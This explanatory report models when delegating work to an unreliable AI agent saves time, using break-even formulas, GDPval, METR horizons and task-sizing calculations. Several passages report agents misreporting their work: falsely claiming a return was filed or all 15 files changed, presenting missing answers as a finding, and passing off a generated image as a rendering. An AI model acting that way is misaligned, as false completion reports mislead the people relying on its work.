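# When Delegating to an Unreliable AI Agent Pays Off, Counting Silent Failures

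## Doing a task, handing it over, or handing it over and checking

Delegating to an AI agent means giving software a whole task while a person stays responsible for the result. The agent is usually faster and cheaper than the person, but it makes mistakes, and some of them look just like correct work. Whether delegation is worthwhile therefore depends on the agent's ability, how long its work takes to check, how many errors the check misses, and how much damage those errors do later. All of these can be expressed in hours and combined into one expected total. A manager makes a similar estimate, mostly by feel, before giving a job to a new employee.

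An AI agent is, roughly, a language model with tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists memory, a computer interface and a web browser among those tools, and calls the tools and the code that connects them to the model "scaffolding". Scaffolding lets the system plan and act with much less human help than a chatbot needs. Definitions of an agent differ between fields. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used products, applies four tests instead of choosing one definition. The system must do most of a task without continuous input from the user, and it must pursue a high-level goal through several steps, which in practice means making at least three tool calls on its own. It must also change things outside the conversation and handle vague instructions across a range of tasks. Claude Code, which writes and runs programs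 from a terminal, and the web browser Perplexity Comet both pass.

Asking an AI for a suggestion differs from delegating a task to it. Someone who asks a chatbot how to word a complaint checks the answer simply by reading it, then keeps the useful parts and writes the letter. If they delegate the complaint instead, the agent sends the letter before they have read it. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, point out that users hand over decisions as well as work. An agent told to "fix a piece of code" has to interpret the request, choose the steps and decide how to report on them. Their paper opens by paraphrasing a Reddit user who supervises most of the agent's actions and finds that this takes "several times longer than just doing it myself".

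Some definitions of delegation, such as the one in *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), include a transfer of responsibility. This report uses a narrower sense, in which the agent does the work but the person who handed it over remains responsible for it, as in most offices today.

### Three options

Suppose an office manager has to turn a quarter's supplier invoices into a spreadsheet of spending by department. The manager can do the task personally, or delegate it and pass the spreadsheet on unchecked. The manager can also delegate it, check the spreadsheet, and redo the task by hand if it fails the check.

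*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models the same three options mathematically. The worker in the model chooses how often to delegate and how much effort to put into checking, and redoes the task from scratch after finding an error. It makes sense to treat the options separately because, for a fixed level of checking, the worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of tasks delegated. The payoff is therefore highest at one extreme, so delegating sixty out of a hundred similar tasks never beats the better of delegating all of them and delegating none. A small change in the agent's reliability, or in the worker's skill at spotting errors, can switch the best choice from one extreme to the other. By contrast, more checking effort catches more errors with diminishing returns, and the best amount can lie anywhere between none and the maximum.

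Assuming that a person redoes the whole task by hand after rejecting an output is a simplification. People also patch a bad draft or ask the agent to try again, and *Management as AI superpower*, an essay on when to delegate from the newsletter One Useful Thing, allows for several rounds before an output is good enough. But redoing the task by hand limits the loss from a rejected output to whatever the person has already spent on it plus the time to do the task once. Huang and colleagues also tried a version in which the worker redoes only part of the task, and their main conclusions held.

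### Failures that show and failures that do not

Suppose the agent writes a program to add up the invoices, and the program crashes. The manager sees an error message and no spreadsheet, loses the time spent on instructions, and starts adding up the invoices without the agent. This is an announced failure, meaning one that the agent reports or that the manager can see without checking.

Now suppose the spreadsheet opens normally and the columns line up, but the total for one department leaves out two invoices. The spreadsheet looks just like a correct one. If the manager accepts it, it becomes a silent failure, which is wrong or incomplete work that a person accepts as a success.

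Such cases are ordinary. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reports a return request as submitted when no return exists. An agent told one of the Reddit users in Mittal and colleagues' collection that a change was in place across 15 files, and the user later found that one of them had never changed. In *Done Is Not Correct* (2026), Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G had agents design mechanical parts by writing code. A part that looks plausible on screen but has its ring of bolt holes on the wrong diameter is a more serious failure than a script that doesn't run, because the error is harder to notice.

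Researchers define silent failure differently. Rodrigues and colleagues count a failure as silent if the part is a valid solid, the agent has claimed completion and at least one requirement fails, whether or not anybody has looked at it. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) defines a failure as invisible if the user does not catch it and leaves with "a false sense of success". The definition used here is closer to the second. One manager may catch a wrong total that another misses, so whether a failure is silent depends on the reader as well as the output. If the user hands over a task and does not check the result, every wrong output without an obvious sign of error becomes a silent failure.

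The errors people miss may be worse than the ones they catch. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to rate written scenarios of delegation going wrong, and the kinds of failure users rated most severe were also the ones they considered hardest to notice. These ratings are opinions about scenarios, not measurements of which failures people notice. Still, a manager who estimates the damage of a missed error from the errors caught so far may well underestimate it.

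Agents have the same trouble with the tools they call. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) planted faults in the tools of six models. The agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but a plausible wrong value in only 58.8%. The second figure overstates how well they detected wrong values, since they also reported problems in 26.8% of trials without a planted fault. A wrong value that the agent accepts can end up in the finished work without a warning.

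### The quantities, and one example

The running example is the invoice task, with invented, round figures. Doing it by hand takes 4 hours, handing it over takes 0.25 hours, and checking one finished spreadsheet takes 0.75 hours. The example assumes that 80% of the spreadsheets the agent presents as finished are right.

| Quantity | Meaning | In the invoice task |
|---|---|---|
| Own cost (H) | The time the person would need to do the task without the agent | 4 hours of sorting and adding |
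| Handover cost (A) | The time and money that instructions, waiting and computing take for one attempt | 0.25 hours, mostly explaining which supplier belongs to which department |
| Checking cost (V) | The time it takes to decide whether one output is acceptable | 0.75 hours comparing rows with invoices |
| Success rate (p) | The chance that an output the agent presents as finished is right | 80% |
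| Completion rate | The share of all tasks attempted that the agent gets right | Also counts against the agent the times it reports that it cannot open the files |
| Detection rate (d) | The chance that a check catches an output that is wrong | How often the comparison turns up a faulty total |
| False alarm rate (f) | The chance that a check rejects an output that is right | The manager misreads a credit note and throws out a sound spreadsheet |
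| Loss (L) | The full cost of an accepted error, including its later repair, in hours | A department overspends because its total was too low, and somebody has to sort it out |
| Human success rate (q) | The chance that the person's own work on the task is right | The manager skips an invoice now and then too |
| Break-even success rate | The value of p above which delegating costs less than doing the task oneself | How reliable the agent has to be before the manager should bother |

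The calculation converts money into the manager's working time. If an hour of the manager's work costs the firm 40 euros, a computing bill of 10 euros counts as a quarter of an hour. Waiting counts only to the extent that it keeps the manager from doing something else.

The success rate and the completion rate are easy to confuse, and papers name them inconsistently. Rodrigues and colleagues use "success rate" for the completion rate in the table and "claim precision" for p. The two can differ a lot. When their agents had to see measurements of a part before declaring it finished, they got about 78% of all attempts right, but 96% of the parts they declared finished were right. On most of the remaining attempts, the agents didn't claim to have finished, which a user can deal with.

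A check needs both a detection rate and a false alarm rate because it can miss bad work or reject good work. A manager who rejects every spreadsheet catches every bad one but gains nothing from the agent, since the false alarm rate is also 100% and every task ends up done by hand. The calculation includes the human success rate so that it counts the manager's mistakes as well as the agent's.

### Expected cost

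The expected cost of an option is its average cost per task over many similar tasks. If a train runs half an hour late one day in ten, a commuter's expected delay is three minutes, even though no single journey is three minutes late. Similarly, an error that wastes 200 hours and gets through once in a hundred tasks adds two hours to the expected cost of every task, including those without the error.

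The tasks need to be similar because an agent that gets 80% of invoice spreadsheets right may do far better or far worse on supplier contracts. One Useful Thing stresses that users cannot reliably tell in advance which complex tasks an AI will be good at. An average is also enough only for people who can absorb the bad cases, not for a firm that a single missed error could bankrupt.

### Which features of a task matter

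Writers on delegation usually analyze the decision by features of the task. Tomašev and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, list eleven: complexity, criticality, uncertainty, duration, cost, resource requirements, constraints, verifiability, reversibility, contextuality (how much background the task needs) and subjectivity. They don't quantify these features, but several correspond fairly directly to the quantities above.

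Verifiability, the difficulty and cost of validating an outcome, affects the checking cost and the detection rate. A computer can check a suitably written mathematical proof, while open-ended research requires either great trust or expensive oversight. Reversibility affects the loss. A person can delete a bad draft of an email, but a sent email, a financial trade or a deleted database has effects that are hard or impossible to undo. Criticality, the severity of the consequences of failure, also affects the loss. Uncertainty about the inputs, the environment and the chance of success makes p harder to know and often lower.

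Success rates are harder to interpret for subjective tasks. "Design a compelling logo" has no objectively correct output, so the success rate measures how often the agent matches one person's taste. The invoice task avoids this problem because its totals are either correct or not.

### Why cheap attempts make the question harder

By some measures, the price of an attempt is falling quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025, and within 18 months it cost 0.04 cents. Buyers do not necessarily see such savings. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds that posted prices, adjusted for model quality, roughly halve each year, but that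 the price per completed task has stopped falling. Newer reasoning models use many more tokens, the units of text that providers bill for, which has offset the savings.

Even so, computing is cheap compared with a professional's time, and judging the result takes that time. One Useful Thing cites GDPval, an OpenAI test that compares AI models with experienced professionals. The professionals needed seven hours per task on average and the models needed minutes, but an expert then took about an hour to check a model's work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) builds an economic theory on the assumption that the cost of automating a task falls exponentially, while human time limits how far the cost of verifying it can fall. Better checking tools could prove that assumption too pessimistic, but cheaper computing alone doesn't make a spreadsheet quicker to check. If the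 agent in the running example cost nothing to run, the manager would still have to write instructions and spend 0.75 hours checking, and a wrong total that the manager missed would do as much damage as before.

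## The break-even point when every failure is noticed

Suppose the manager judges spreadsheets perfectly, spotting every wrong one and never rejecting a right one. Suppose also that the agent always delivers something it presents as finished. One attempt then costs A + V, the handover plus the check, however it turns out. If the output is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − p, the manager also does the task by hand, which costs H. The expected cost of delegating is therefore

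A + V + (1 − p)H.

Doing the task without the agent costs H, so delegating saves pH − (A + V) hours on average. That saving is positive when

p > (A + V)/H.

The right-hand side is the break-even success rate. In the invoice task, the handover and the check together take 1 hour and the manual job takes 4, so the break-even rate is 25%. At the assumed success rate of 80%, the expected time is 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.8 hours, against 4 without the agent. The manager has an 80% chance of finishing in 1 hour and a 20% chance of needing 5. With exactly 4 hours left before a deadline, a manager might reasonably do the job manually, because a failure by the agent would mean missing the deadline.

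With a 25% threshold, an agent can fail most of the time and still be worth using. A failure that the manager notices wastes 1 hour, while a success saves 3, so one success makes up for three failures. The threshold is much higher for short tasks. If the invoices took only 1.25 hours by hand and the overhead stayed at 1 hour, the threshold would be 80% and the agent would save nothing on average. If they took less than an hour, even an agent that never failed would waste time.

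The formula also shows how much time an improvement saves. Cutting ten minutes from the check saves ten minutes on every task, whatever the agent's success rate. Raising the success rate by ten percentage points saves a tenth of H on average, which is 24 minutes here but four hours on a 40-hour task.

### Trying again

A manager who rejects a spreadsheet can also run the agent again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p regardless of what happened before, a task takes 1/p attempts on average. At an 80% success rate, 100 tasks need on average 100 first attempts, 20 second attempts, 4 third attempts and so on, or 125 in all. Retrying until success therefore takes an average of (A + V)/p, or 1.25 hours for the invoice task, which is less than the 1.8 hours when the manager redoes failures by hand.

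The threshold stays the same, because (A + V)/p is less than H exactly when p is greater than (A + V)/H. After a failure, the manager faces the original choice again, since the hour already spent can't be recovered. Another attempt is therefore worth making if the first one was; otherwise, each retry adds to the expected loss.

All of this assumes that attempts are independent, and they usually aren't. Suppose the agent's 80% comes from handling four tasks in five perfectly and always failing on the fifth, perhaps because one supplier sends handwritten invoices that it can't read. Every retry on that fifth task will fail, so a manager who keeps retrying until the agent succeeds will never finish. A manager who tries twice before giving up spends 1 hour on each of the four tasks and 6 hours on the fifth, an average of 2 hours. The average would be 1.8 hours if the manager gave up after one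 failure, and 1.36 hours with two tries if attempts were independent.

Less extreme cases call for a stopping rule. Take an agent that is right 95% of the time on four-fifths of the tasks and 20% of the time on the rest, which again averages 80%. A rejected spreadsheet probably belongs to the hard group, so the second attempt succeeds only 35% of the time. If that fails too, the third succeeds about 21% of the time. The manager should delegate another attempt only if its chance of success is above the 25% threshold, which here means trying twice and then doing the spreadsheet by hand.

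On the other hand, *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) points out that a professional who has seen a bad output can correct the instructions, which probably raises the chance of success next time, and may also review the next attempt faster. The paper doesn't measure either effect. A retry seems more promising when the manager knows what went wrong than when the manager simply reruns the task.

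### Mollick's equation and the Futzing Fraction

Ethan Mollick, the business school professor who writes One Useful Thing, published a version of this calculation in January 2026 as the "equation of agentic work". Its three variables are Human Baseline Time (H), Probability of Success (p) and AI Process Time (A + V), which covers requesting an output, waiting for it and evaluating it.

Mollick advises delegating a one-hour task that takes thirty minutes to check only if the chance of success is "very high". The formula gives a lower threshold, a little over 50% once a few minutes of prompting are included. But the advice makes practical sense, because even at an 80% success rate the person would save less than 18 minutes on average.

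The essay then works through a longer case, using its GDPval figures of seven hours to do the task by hand and one hour to check the output. GPT-5.2 ties or beats the human expert 72% of the time. Mollick concludes that trying the model once, and doing the work by hand if the output is bad, saves three hours on average. With those inputs, the formula gives a saving of 0.72 × 7 − 1, or about four hours, minus the time spent writing the prompt. It gives roughly three hours if the check takes 109 minutes, the review time that the GDPval paper reports. The longer check also nearly doubles the break-even success rate.

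The programmer Glyph (2025), in *The Futzing Fraction*, starts from the habit of retrying. The fraction is

(W + I + C + E)/(P × H),

where W is the time to write a prompt, I the time the model takes to run, C the time to check the output, and E the model's price converted into working time. W, I and E add up to the handover cost A, and C is the checking cost V. The whole fraction is thus the cost of retrying until success, divided by the cost of doing the task by hand. Anything above 1 is a loss. The invoice task scores 0.31.

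Glyph's example is a 45-minute task with five minutes of prompting, five of checking, one of waiting and a negligible price. The fraction is 0.49 if half the attempts succeed, 0.98 if one in four does and 1.22 if only one in five does. The break-even success rate is 11/45, or about 24%. P in this fraction is an average over attempts, so a model that typically needs four prompts counts as 25% even if its first prompt almost never works and its fourth almost always does. That gives the right average time for somebody who keeps prompting until the model succeeds, but it would mislead somebody who plans to stop after two prompts.

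Most of Glyph's essay is about why people get these inputs wrong. Users remember the ten-minute prompt that finished a four-hour job and forget the ones that produced rubbish, so they tend to overestimate P and underestimate C. Glyph compares this to a slot machine and imagines somebody who wins the four-hour jackpot after spending six hours on ten-minute prompts. That would be one success in 36 attempts, when breaking even on such short attempts requires one in 24. The argument rests on general findings about memory and bias, with no measurements of people using AI, but the remedy takes little effort. Deciding beforehand how much time the agent gets corrects for this bias and also limits the time lost on tasks it will never complete.

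### GDPval

GDPval supplies measured values for most of the terms in the formula. Patwardhan and colleagues chose nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, and 44 mostly digital occupations within them. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience built 1,320 tasks from their own work, such as quoting a price to a client or writing up an insurance investigation. For the 220 tasks that OpenAI released publicly, other experts in the same occupation judged whether the model's output or a human professional's was better, without being told which was which.

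These 220 tasks took a professional 404 minutes on average, worth $361 at median wages. The professionals reported the times themselves, and other experts corrected them. Review times came from the graders' software. An expert grading a task for the first time needed 109 minutes on average, or $86. Mollick and others quote "about an hour", which is therefore too low for a first review.

The 109 minutes may be too long or too short for an ordinary user. The graders had to read an unfamiliar request and its files, which a manager who wrote the request would already know. But they also had a finished human version beside the model's, and only had to choose between them.

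Dividing 109 by 404 gives a break-even success rate of 27%, or slightly more if the model's running time is included. Measured in money instead of time, the break-even rate is about 24%. The paper compares three workflows: using the model's output without review, trying the model once and redoing the task if it loses, and trying the model repeatedly. The table shows how many times faster each workflow is than an unaided expert, so a figure below 1 means the workflow is slower than the expert working alone.

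| Model | Share of comparisons won | Output used without review | One try, then by hand | Repeated tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-4o is below the threshold and loses time in both workflows that include a review, and repeated tries roughly double the time the work takes. o4-mini is just above the threshold and saves very little time. GPT-5 produces its output 90 times faster than a person, but reviewing it and redoing the failures reduce the speedup to 12%. The savings in money are somewhat larger, with the work 1.18 times cheaper with one try and 1.63 times cheaper with repeated tries.

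The figures in the last column match the formula for unlimited attempts, each with the model's average chance of winning. But One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work* describes the workflow as a couple of attempts followed by doing the work by hand, and reports that it makes experts "forty percent faster and sixty percent cheaper". With two attempts, the paper's formula gives GPT-5 a speedup of about 1.21, not 1.39. Work that is 1.63 times cheaper costs 39% less, not 60%.

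The paper's results also show why the attempts can't be treated as independent draws with the same average win rate. Win rates differ widely between occupations, and they are highest on tasks of under two hours and fall steadily as tasks get longer. A model that has just failed has therefore probably met one of its harder tasks. Even the figures for a single try are a little too favorable, because they multiply the average failure rate by the average task length, when failures are concentrated in the long tasks that take the most time to redo.

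The formula includes the model's running time and the review, but not the time spent writing the instructions, since GDPval's detailed requests already existed. In the one-try workflow GPT-5 saves about 44 minutes per task, so an expert who needed 44 minutes to write such a request would gain nothing. Shorter requests may take less time to write, but GPT-5 did worse when Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length, removing hints such as where in the files to find the data. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, add that real office work involves going back and forth over what the client wants, while every GDPval task is a single self-contained request.

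However, the success rate depends on what the user will accept, and counting every loss to an expert as a failure is harsh. Other experts rated a sample of GPT-5's losing outputs. The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar", and only about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". If the same held for all of GPT-5's losses, about 82% of its outputs would have been usable, and a user content with usable work would have finished roughly twice as fast as an unaided expert.

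These model scores are out of date. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), from April, lists GPT-5.5 as matching or beating the professionals in 84.9% of comparisons, and Claude Opus 4.7 in 80.3%. No later model seems to have a published score against humans. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), from July, reports only GDPval-AA, a version run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. GPT-5.6 Sol scores 1,748 points on that version and GPT-5.5 scores 1,494, but Brand and Burnham explain that it compares models only with one another, so the points don't translate into a success rate. EconoTimes (October 2026) noted that OpenAI gave no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra either.

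With GPT-5.5's score and the human times from 2025, trying the model once and then redoing any failures takes a little under three hours, including 109 minutes of review, instead of 404 minutes. That is a speedup of about 2.3. Even if a model never lost, its work would still need review unless people knew that in advance, so the speedup can't exceed 3.7. Brand and Burnham also expect people to spend relatively more of their time checking in everyday work. Beyond this point, faster or more reliable checking helps more than another few points on the benchmark.

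### The error that nobody rejects

In each of these calculations, a wrong output leads only to another attempt or a day's work by hand. None includes the loss L from an error that the checker accepts. Mollick's success rate counts outputs that meet the user's bar, so a spreadsheet with an unnoticed wrong total would count as a success. Glyph acknowledges that an error can go unnoticed and cause damage, but the fraction doesn't include that damage. Patwardhan and colleagues say their analysis leaves out the cost of catastrophic mistakes. It also leaves out the chance that the human's version is bad, which makes the model look worse than it should.

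Their own graders give some reason to doubt that checks are perfect. Two experts comparing the same pair of outputs agreed only 71% of the time. Much of that disagreement may be about taste, since the graders were choosing the better output, not looking for errors, but it still shows that one expert's approval isn't conclusive.

About 3% of GPT-5's rated failures were catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and recommending fraud. In the formula, a wrong diagnosis and a badly formatted slide deck have the same cost, because the reviewer catches both and redoes the work.

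## Which success rate to put into the calculation

The invoice task's 80% success rate is invented. As of late 2026, measured rates for good recent agents range from zero to about 85%. They vary so much because each rate depends on the agent, the set of tasks, and who or what judges the results.

### What three measurements count as success

The Remote Labor Index has a strict standard for success. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients, such as product animations and apartment renderings. An agent succeeds only if human judges find its work at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026)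 reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

Better models explain only part of that rise. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. The Center for AI Safety now gives agents up to 24 hours and over 30 professional applications. It also adds a second agent that criticizes each draft until it approves one or the budget runs out. Somebody who pastes a client's brief into a chat window shouldn't expect the same success rate.

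The choice of judge matters about as much. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, the judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25%. In one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator instead of a rendering of its own crude 3D model, which a judge can notice only by opening the 3D file. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so AI judges' scores can help in choosing an agent, but they are risky to use as p.

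Even a low success rate can save money on jobs this large. Brand and Burnham estimate that the average project takes 29 hours and costs $600, so a 41.3% success rate saves about $248 per project before the costs of computing and checking. At Fable 5's 15.8%, the saving was only $95. The Center for AI Safety let that model spend up to $150 on computing per project, so a run that used the whole budget would have lost money on average even if checking had been free.

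OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) covers research tasks that OpenAI staff hand to agents, which is closer to everyday delegation. It counts a task as a success if the agent finishes without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, it estimates a success rate of 46% in October, up from 23% in March. The rate also varies by kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

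These rates could be too high or too low for another user. Researchers presumably hand over tasks they think an agent could complete, which pushes the rate up. The Rundown AI also reports that the success charts in OpenAI's September report excluded uncertain outcomes. On the other hand, a rate of unaided success leaves out tasks that an agent completed after one hint. In the September report, more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours had required at least one human intervention (Fortune, 2026). For the office manager, a spreadsheet that needed a five-minute hint is a success that took slightly longer to hand over.

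The research group Epoch AI tests agents on its own staff's work and judges them by the standards it applies to employees. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two leading models' outputs satisfied an average of 65% of the items on a grading checklist. That figure can't serve as p, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those outputs if an employee had submitted it. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees.

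One failure in the October round would have been easy to miss. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with such a small token budget that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models under test. Epoch's results also exclude a basic chart-making task, which Hong and colleagues removed because Fable 5.1 now usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch has partly automated that step. An organization that tests only unsolved tasks will keep measuring failure even as it delegates more of its work.

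Rates for a particular kind of work are therefore more useful than overall averages. Suppose handing over and checking a research task takes 40% as long as doing it by hand. A researcher who used the 46% figure for everything would delegate both the monitoring and the serving code, while one who used the separate rates would delegate only the monitoring.

### How success depends on the length of a task

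METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, summarizes an agent's ability as a length of time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take on tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing. The agent itself may need only minutes. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), METR has several software engineers attempt each of 228 tasks under a timer, has agents attempt the same tasks repeatedly, and fits a curve of agent success against human time.

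A horizon is only one point on that curve, and somebody delegating a two-hour task to an agent with an eight-hour horizon needs a different point. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to get one in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose the manager delegates a whole year's invoices instead of a quarter's. If the agent gets each quarter right 80% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all four right 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41%, of the time. Ord's model applies the same reasoning to every hour of human work. The agent has a constant chance of going wrong per hour, called the hazard and written λ, and its chance of completing a task of t hours is

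e^(−λt).

The success rate then halves each time the task length increases by one horizon. An agent with an eight-hour horizon succeeds on 84% of two-hour tasks and 25% of sixteen-hour tasks. An 80% success rate requires tasks no longer than about a third of the horizon, and a 99% rate requires tasks no longer than about a seventieth, which is seven minutes for this agent.

Ord found that such a curve roughly fits METR's 2025 results, although it has only one adjustable number per agent and METR's own curve has two. A plausible reason is that a task is a chain of steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it, which would make the chance of success fall roughly exponentially with the number of steps. METR observes in its blog post on the paper that agents seem to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps.

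Later evidence fits a constant hazard less well. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's data and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Under a constant hazard, the success rate of an agent with a one-hour horizon should fall from 98% to 71% over that range.

OpenAI's figures allow another rough test of the constant-hazard model. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports success rates of 46% on tasks of two to four hours and 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Tasks in the longer band are about twice as long, so a constant hazard would give a success rate of 0.46 squared, or 21%. The same calculation gives 5% for March, when the measured rate was 13%.

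A mixture of easy and hard work could produce this pattern even if every kind of task had a constant hazard. As tasks get longer, the agent soon stops completing the hard kinds, and most of the remaining successes come from easy kinds it can sustain for hours. Agents that test and repair their work as they go would also do better on long tasks than the model implies. OpenAI's bands can't distinguish between these explanations, and researchers may also choose their long tasks more carefully.

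On the Remote Labor Index, success rates were flat or rose slightly with project length when the Center for AI Safety grouped projects by how long they took the freelancer. Agents can't transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly, but they finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. Benchmarks with longer tasks don't necessarily have lower scores either. In February 2026, by Brand and Burnham's count, the top score was 74% on GDPval's seven-hour tasks and only 30% on APEX-Agents, a set of two-hour tasks in banking, consulting and law that its creators deliberately made hard for models.

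The half-life model can therefore use a success rate measured at one task length to estimate the rate at another, within the same kind of work. Applying a horizon from one kind of work to another can give badly wrong estimates. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) cites a finding that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which the agent operates a computer by looking at the screen. A five-hour horizon in programming would shrink to between three and eight minutes on such tasks.

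METR's measurements have also become less precise as agents have improved. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in March, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The agent was near the limit of what the test could measure, because the test contained few very long tasks. METR also lacked usable human times for 29% of its tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculates that every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3 if the human times had a systematic error as large as the differences between individual engineers. Such an error would barely change how quickly horizons double, but a person deciding what to delegate needs the horizon itself.

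METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 20, 2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Some capabilities continue to improve exponentially, but models lag on tasks that call for judgment. METR's researchers found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Someone who wants to delegate the choice of a research direction should therefore assume a lower success rate than the programming time horizon implies.

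### How large a piece to hand over

A person with weeks of work to delegate can choose how much to hand over at a time. Smaller pieces succeed more often and waste less work when they fail, but each needs its own instructions.

Suppose the person notices every failure and retries until the piece is right. One attempt at a piece of t hours costs c₀ + c₁t, where c₀ is the fixed overhead and c₁ is the extra handover and checking time for each hour of work in the piece. Under a constant hazard a piece takes e^(λt) attempts on average, so each hour's worth of finished work costs

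(c₀ + c₁t) × e^(λt) / t.

This cost is lowest where its logarithm stops falling, which happens when c₁/(c₀ + c₁t) + λ = 1/t. Multiplying out gives

λt(c₀ + c₁t) = c₀.

If an agent has an eight-hour horizon (λ = 0.087 per hour) and each piece of work carries an overhead of half an hour plus 0.1 hours per hour of work, the best piece is about 5.5 hours long and succeeds 62% of the time.

| Length of piece | Success rate | Cost of one attempt | Cost per hour of finished work |
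|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 92% | 0.6 hours | 39 minutes |
| 2 hours | 84% | 0.7 hours | 25 minutes |
| 4 hours | 71% | 0.9 hours | 19 minutes |
| 5.5 hours | 62% | 1.05 hours | 18 minutes |
| 8 hours | 50% | 1.3 hours | 20 minutes |
| 16 hours | 25% | 2.1 hours | 32 minutes |

A person who insisted on 92% reliability would spend twice as much time as one who accepted a failure rate of more than a third. If the overhead didn't grow with the length of the piece, the best piece would be 11.5 hours long and would fail 63% of the time. Smaller pieces work better when instructions take less time to give. With a fixed overhead of 6 minutes instead of 30, the best length drops to 2.9 hours.

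The exact length matters little, since any length between four and eight hours keeps the cost within about 6% of the minimum. This helps because nobody knows the horizon well. If the true horizon were 2.3 times shorter than eight hours, a person who stuck to 5.5-hour pieces would spend 18% more than necessary, and if it were 2.3 times longer, 8% more. The shape of the curve isn't critical either. With a curve like the ones METR fits, where the odds of success halve each time the length doubles, the best length is 6.3 hours.

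The assumption about retries matters more. If a second attempt never succeeds where the first one failed, the person has to redo each failed piece by hand, which takes most of a working day for a 5.5-hour piece. The best piece length is then about 2.7 hours, with 79% success, and each hour of finished work takes 30 minutes of the person's time. The formula also assumes that the work splits into independent pieces. Spending half an hour fitting each piece to its neighbors would double the fixed overhead.

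### The same task, run again

Retries help only if an agent's results vary between runs of the same task. An agent with a 50% success rate will complete half of its tasks five times in a row if it always succeeds on the same ones, but only about 3% of them if each run has an independent 50% chance of success.

A group at Princeton University measured this variation in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). They ran 14 models several times on the same tasks, taken from a benchmark of questions for a general assistant and another of simulated customer service. Agents often failed a task on one run and completed it on another. The paper also measured how well agents coped with changed conditions, how predictable their failures were and how much harm they did. Newer models were clearly more accurate than older ones but only slightly more reliable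 on these measures.

The Princeton group treats inconsistency as a defect, which it is for an agent that issues refunds with nobody watching. But some inconsistency helps a manager who notices every bad spreadsheet and can retry, because another attempt may succeed. If the agent is consistent, the manager can instead learn which tasks it always fails, such as handwritten invoices, and send those straight to a person. The agent's success rate on the remaining tasks is then higher.

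Inconsistency also makes some published rates misleading. A developer who reports the share of tasks an agent solves at least once in five runs could truthfully report 97% for an agent that has a 50% chance of solving each task on every run. The right rate for someone who runs it once is 50%.

### Estimating a rate from one's own tasks

The most relevant success rate comes from the user's own work, and the manager can measure it fairly easily because last year's invoices already have known totals. The agent can redo old quarters for several departments, and the manager can compare each spreadsheet with the corrected one on file. The agent must not have access to the old totals, and somebody should have checked them, since a mistake in the old spreadsheet would make a correct result look wrong.

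The manager should decide beforehand what counts as acceptable and use tasks in the order they arrive, including the dull ones. It also helps to note how long each task would take by hand and whether the agent presented its output as finished, since p covers only outputs presented that way.

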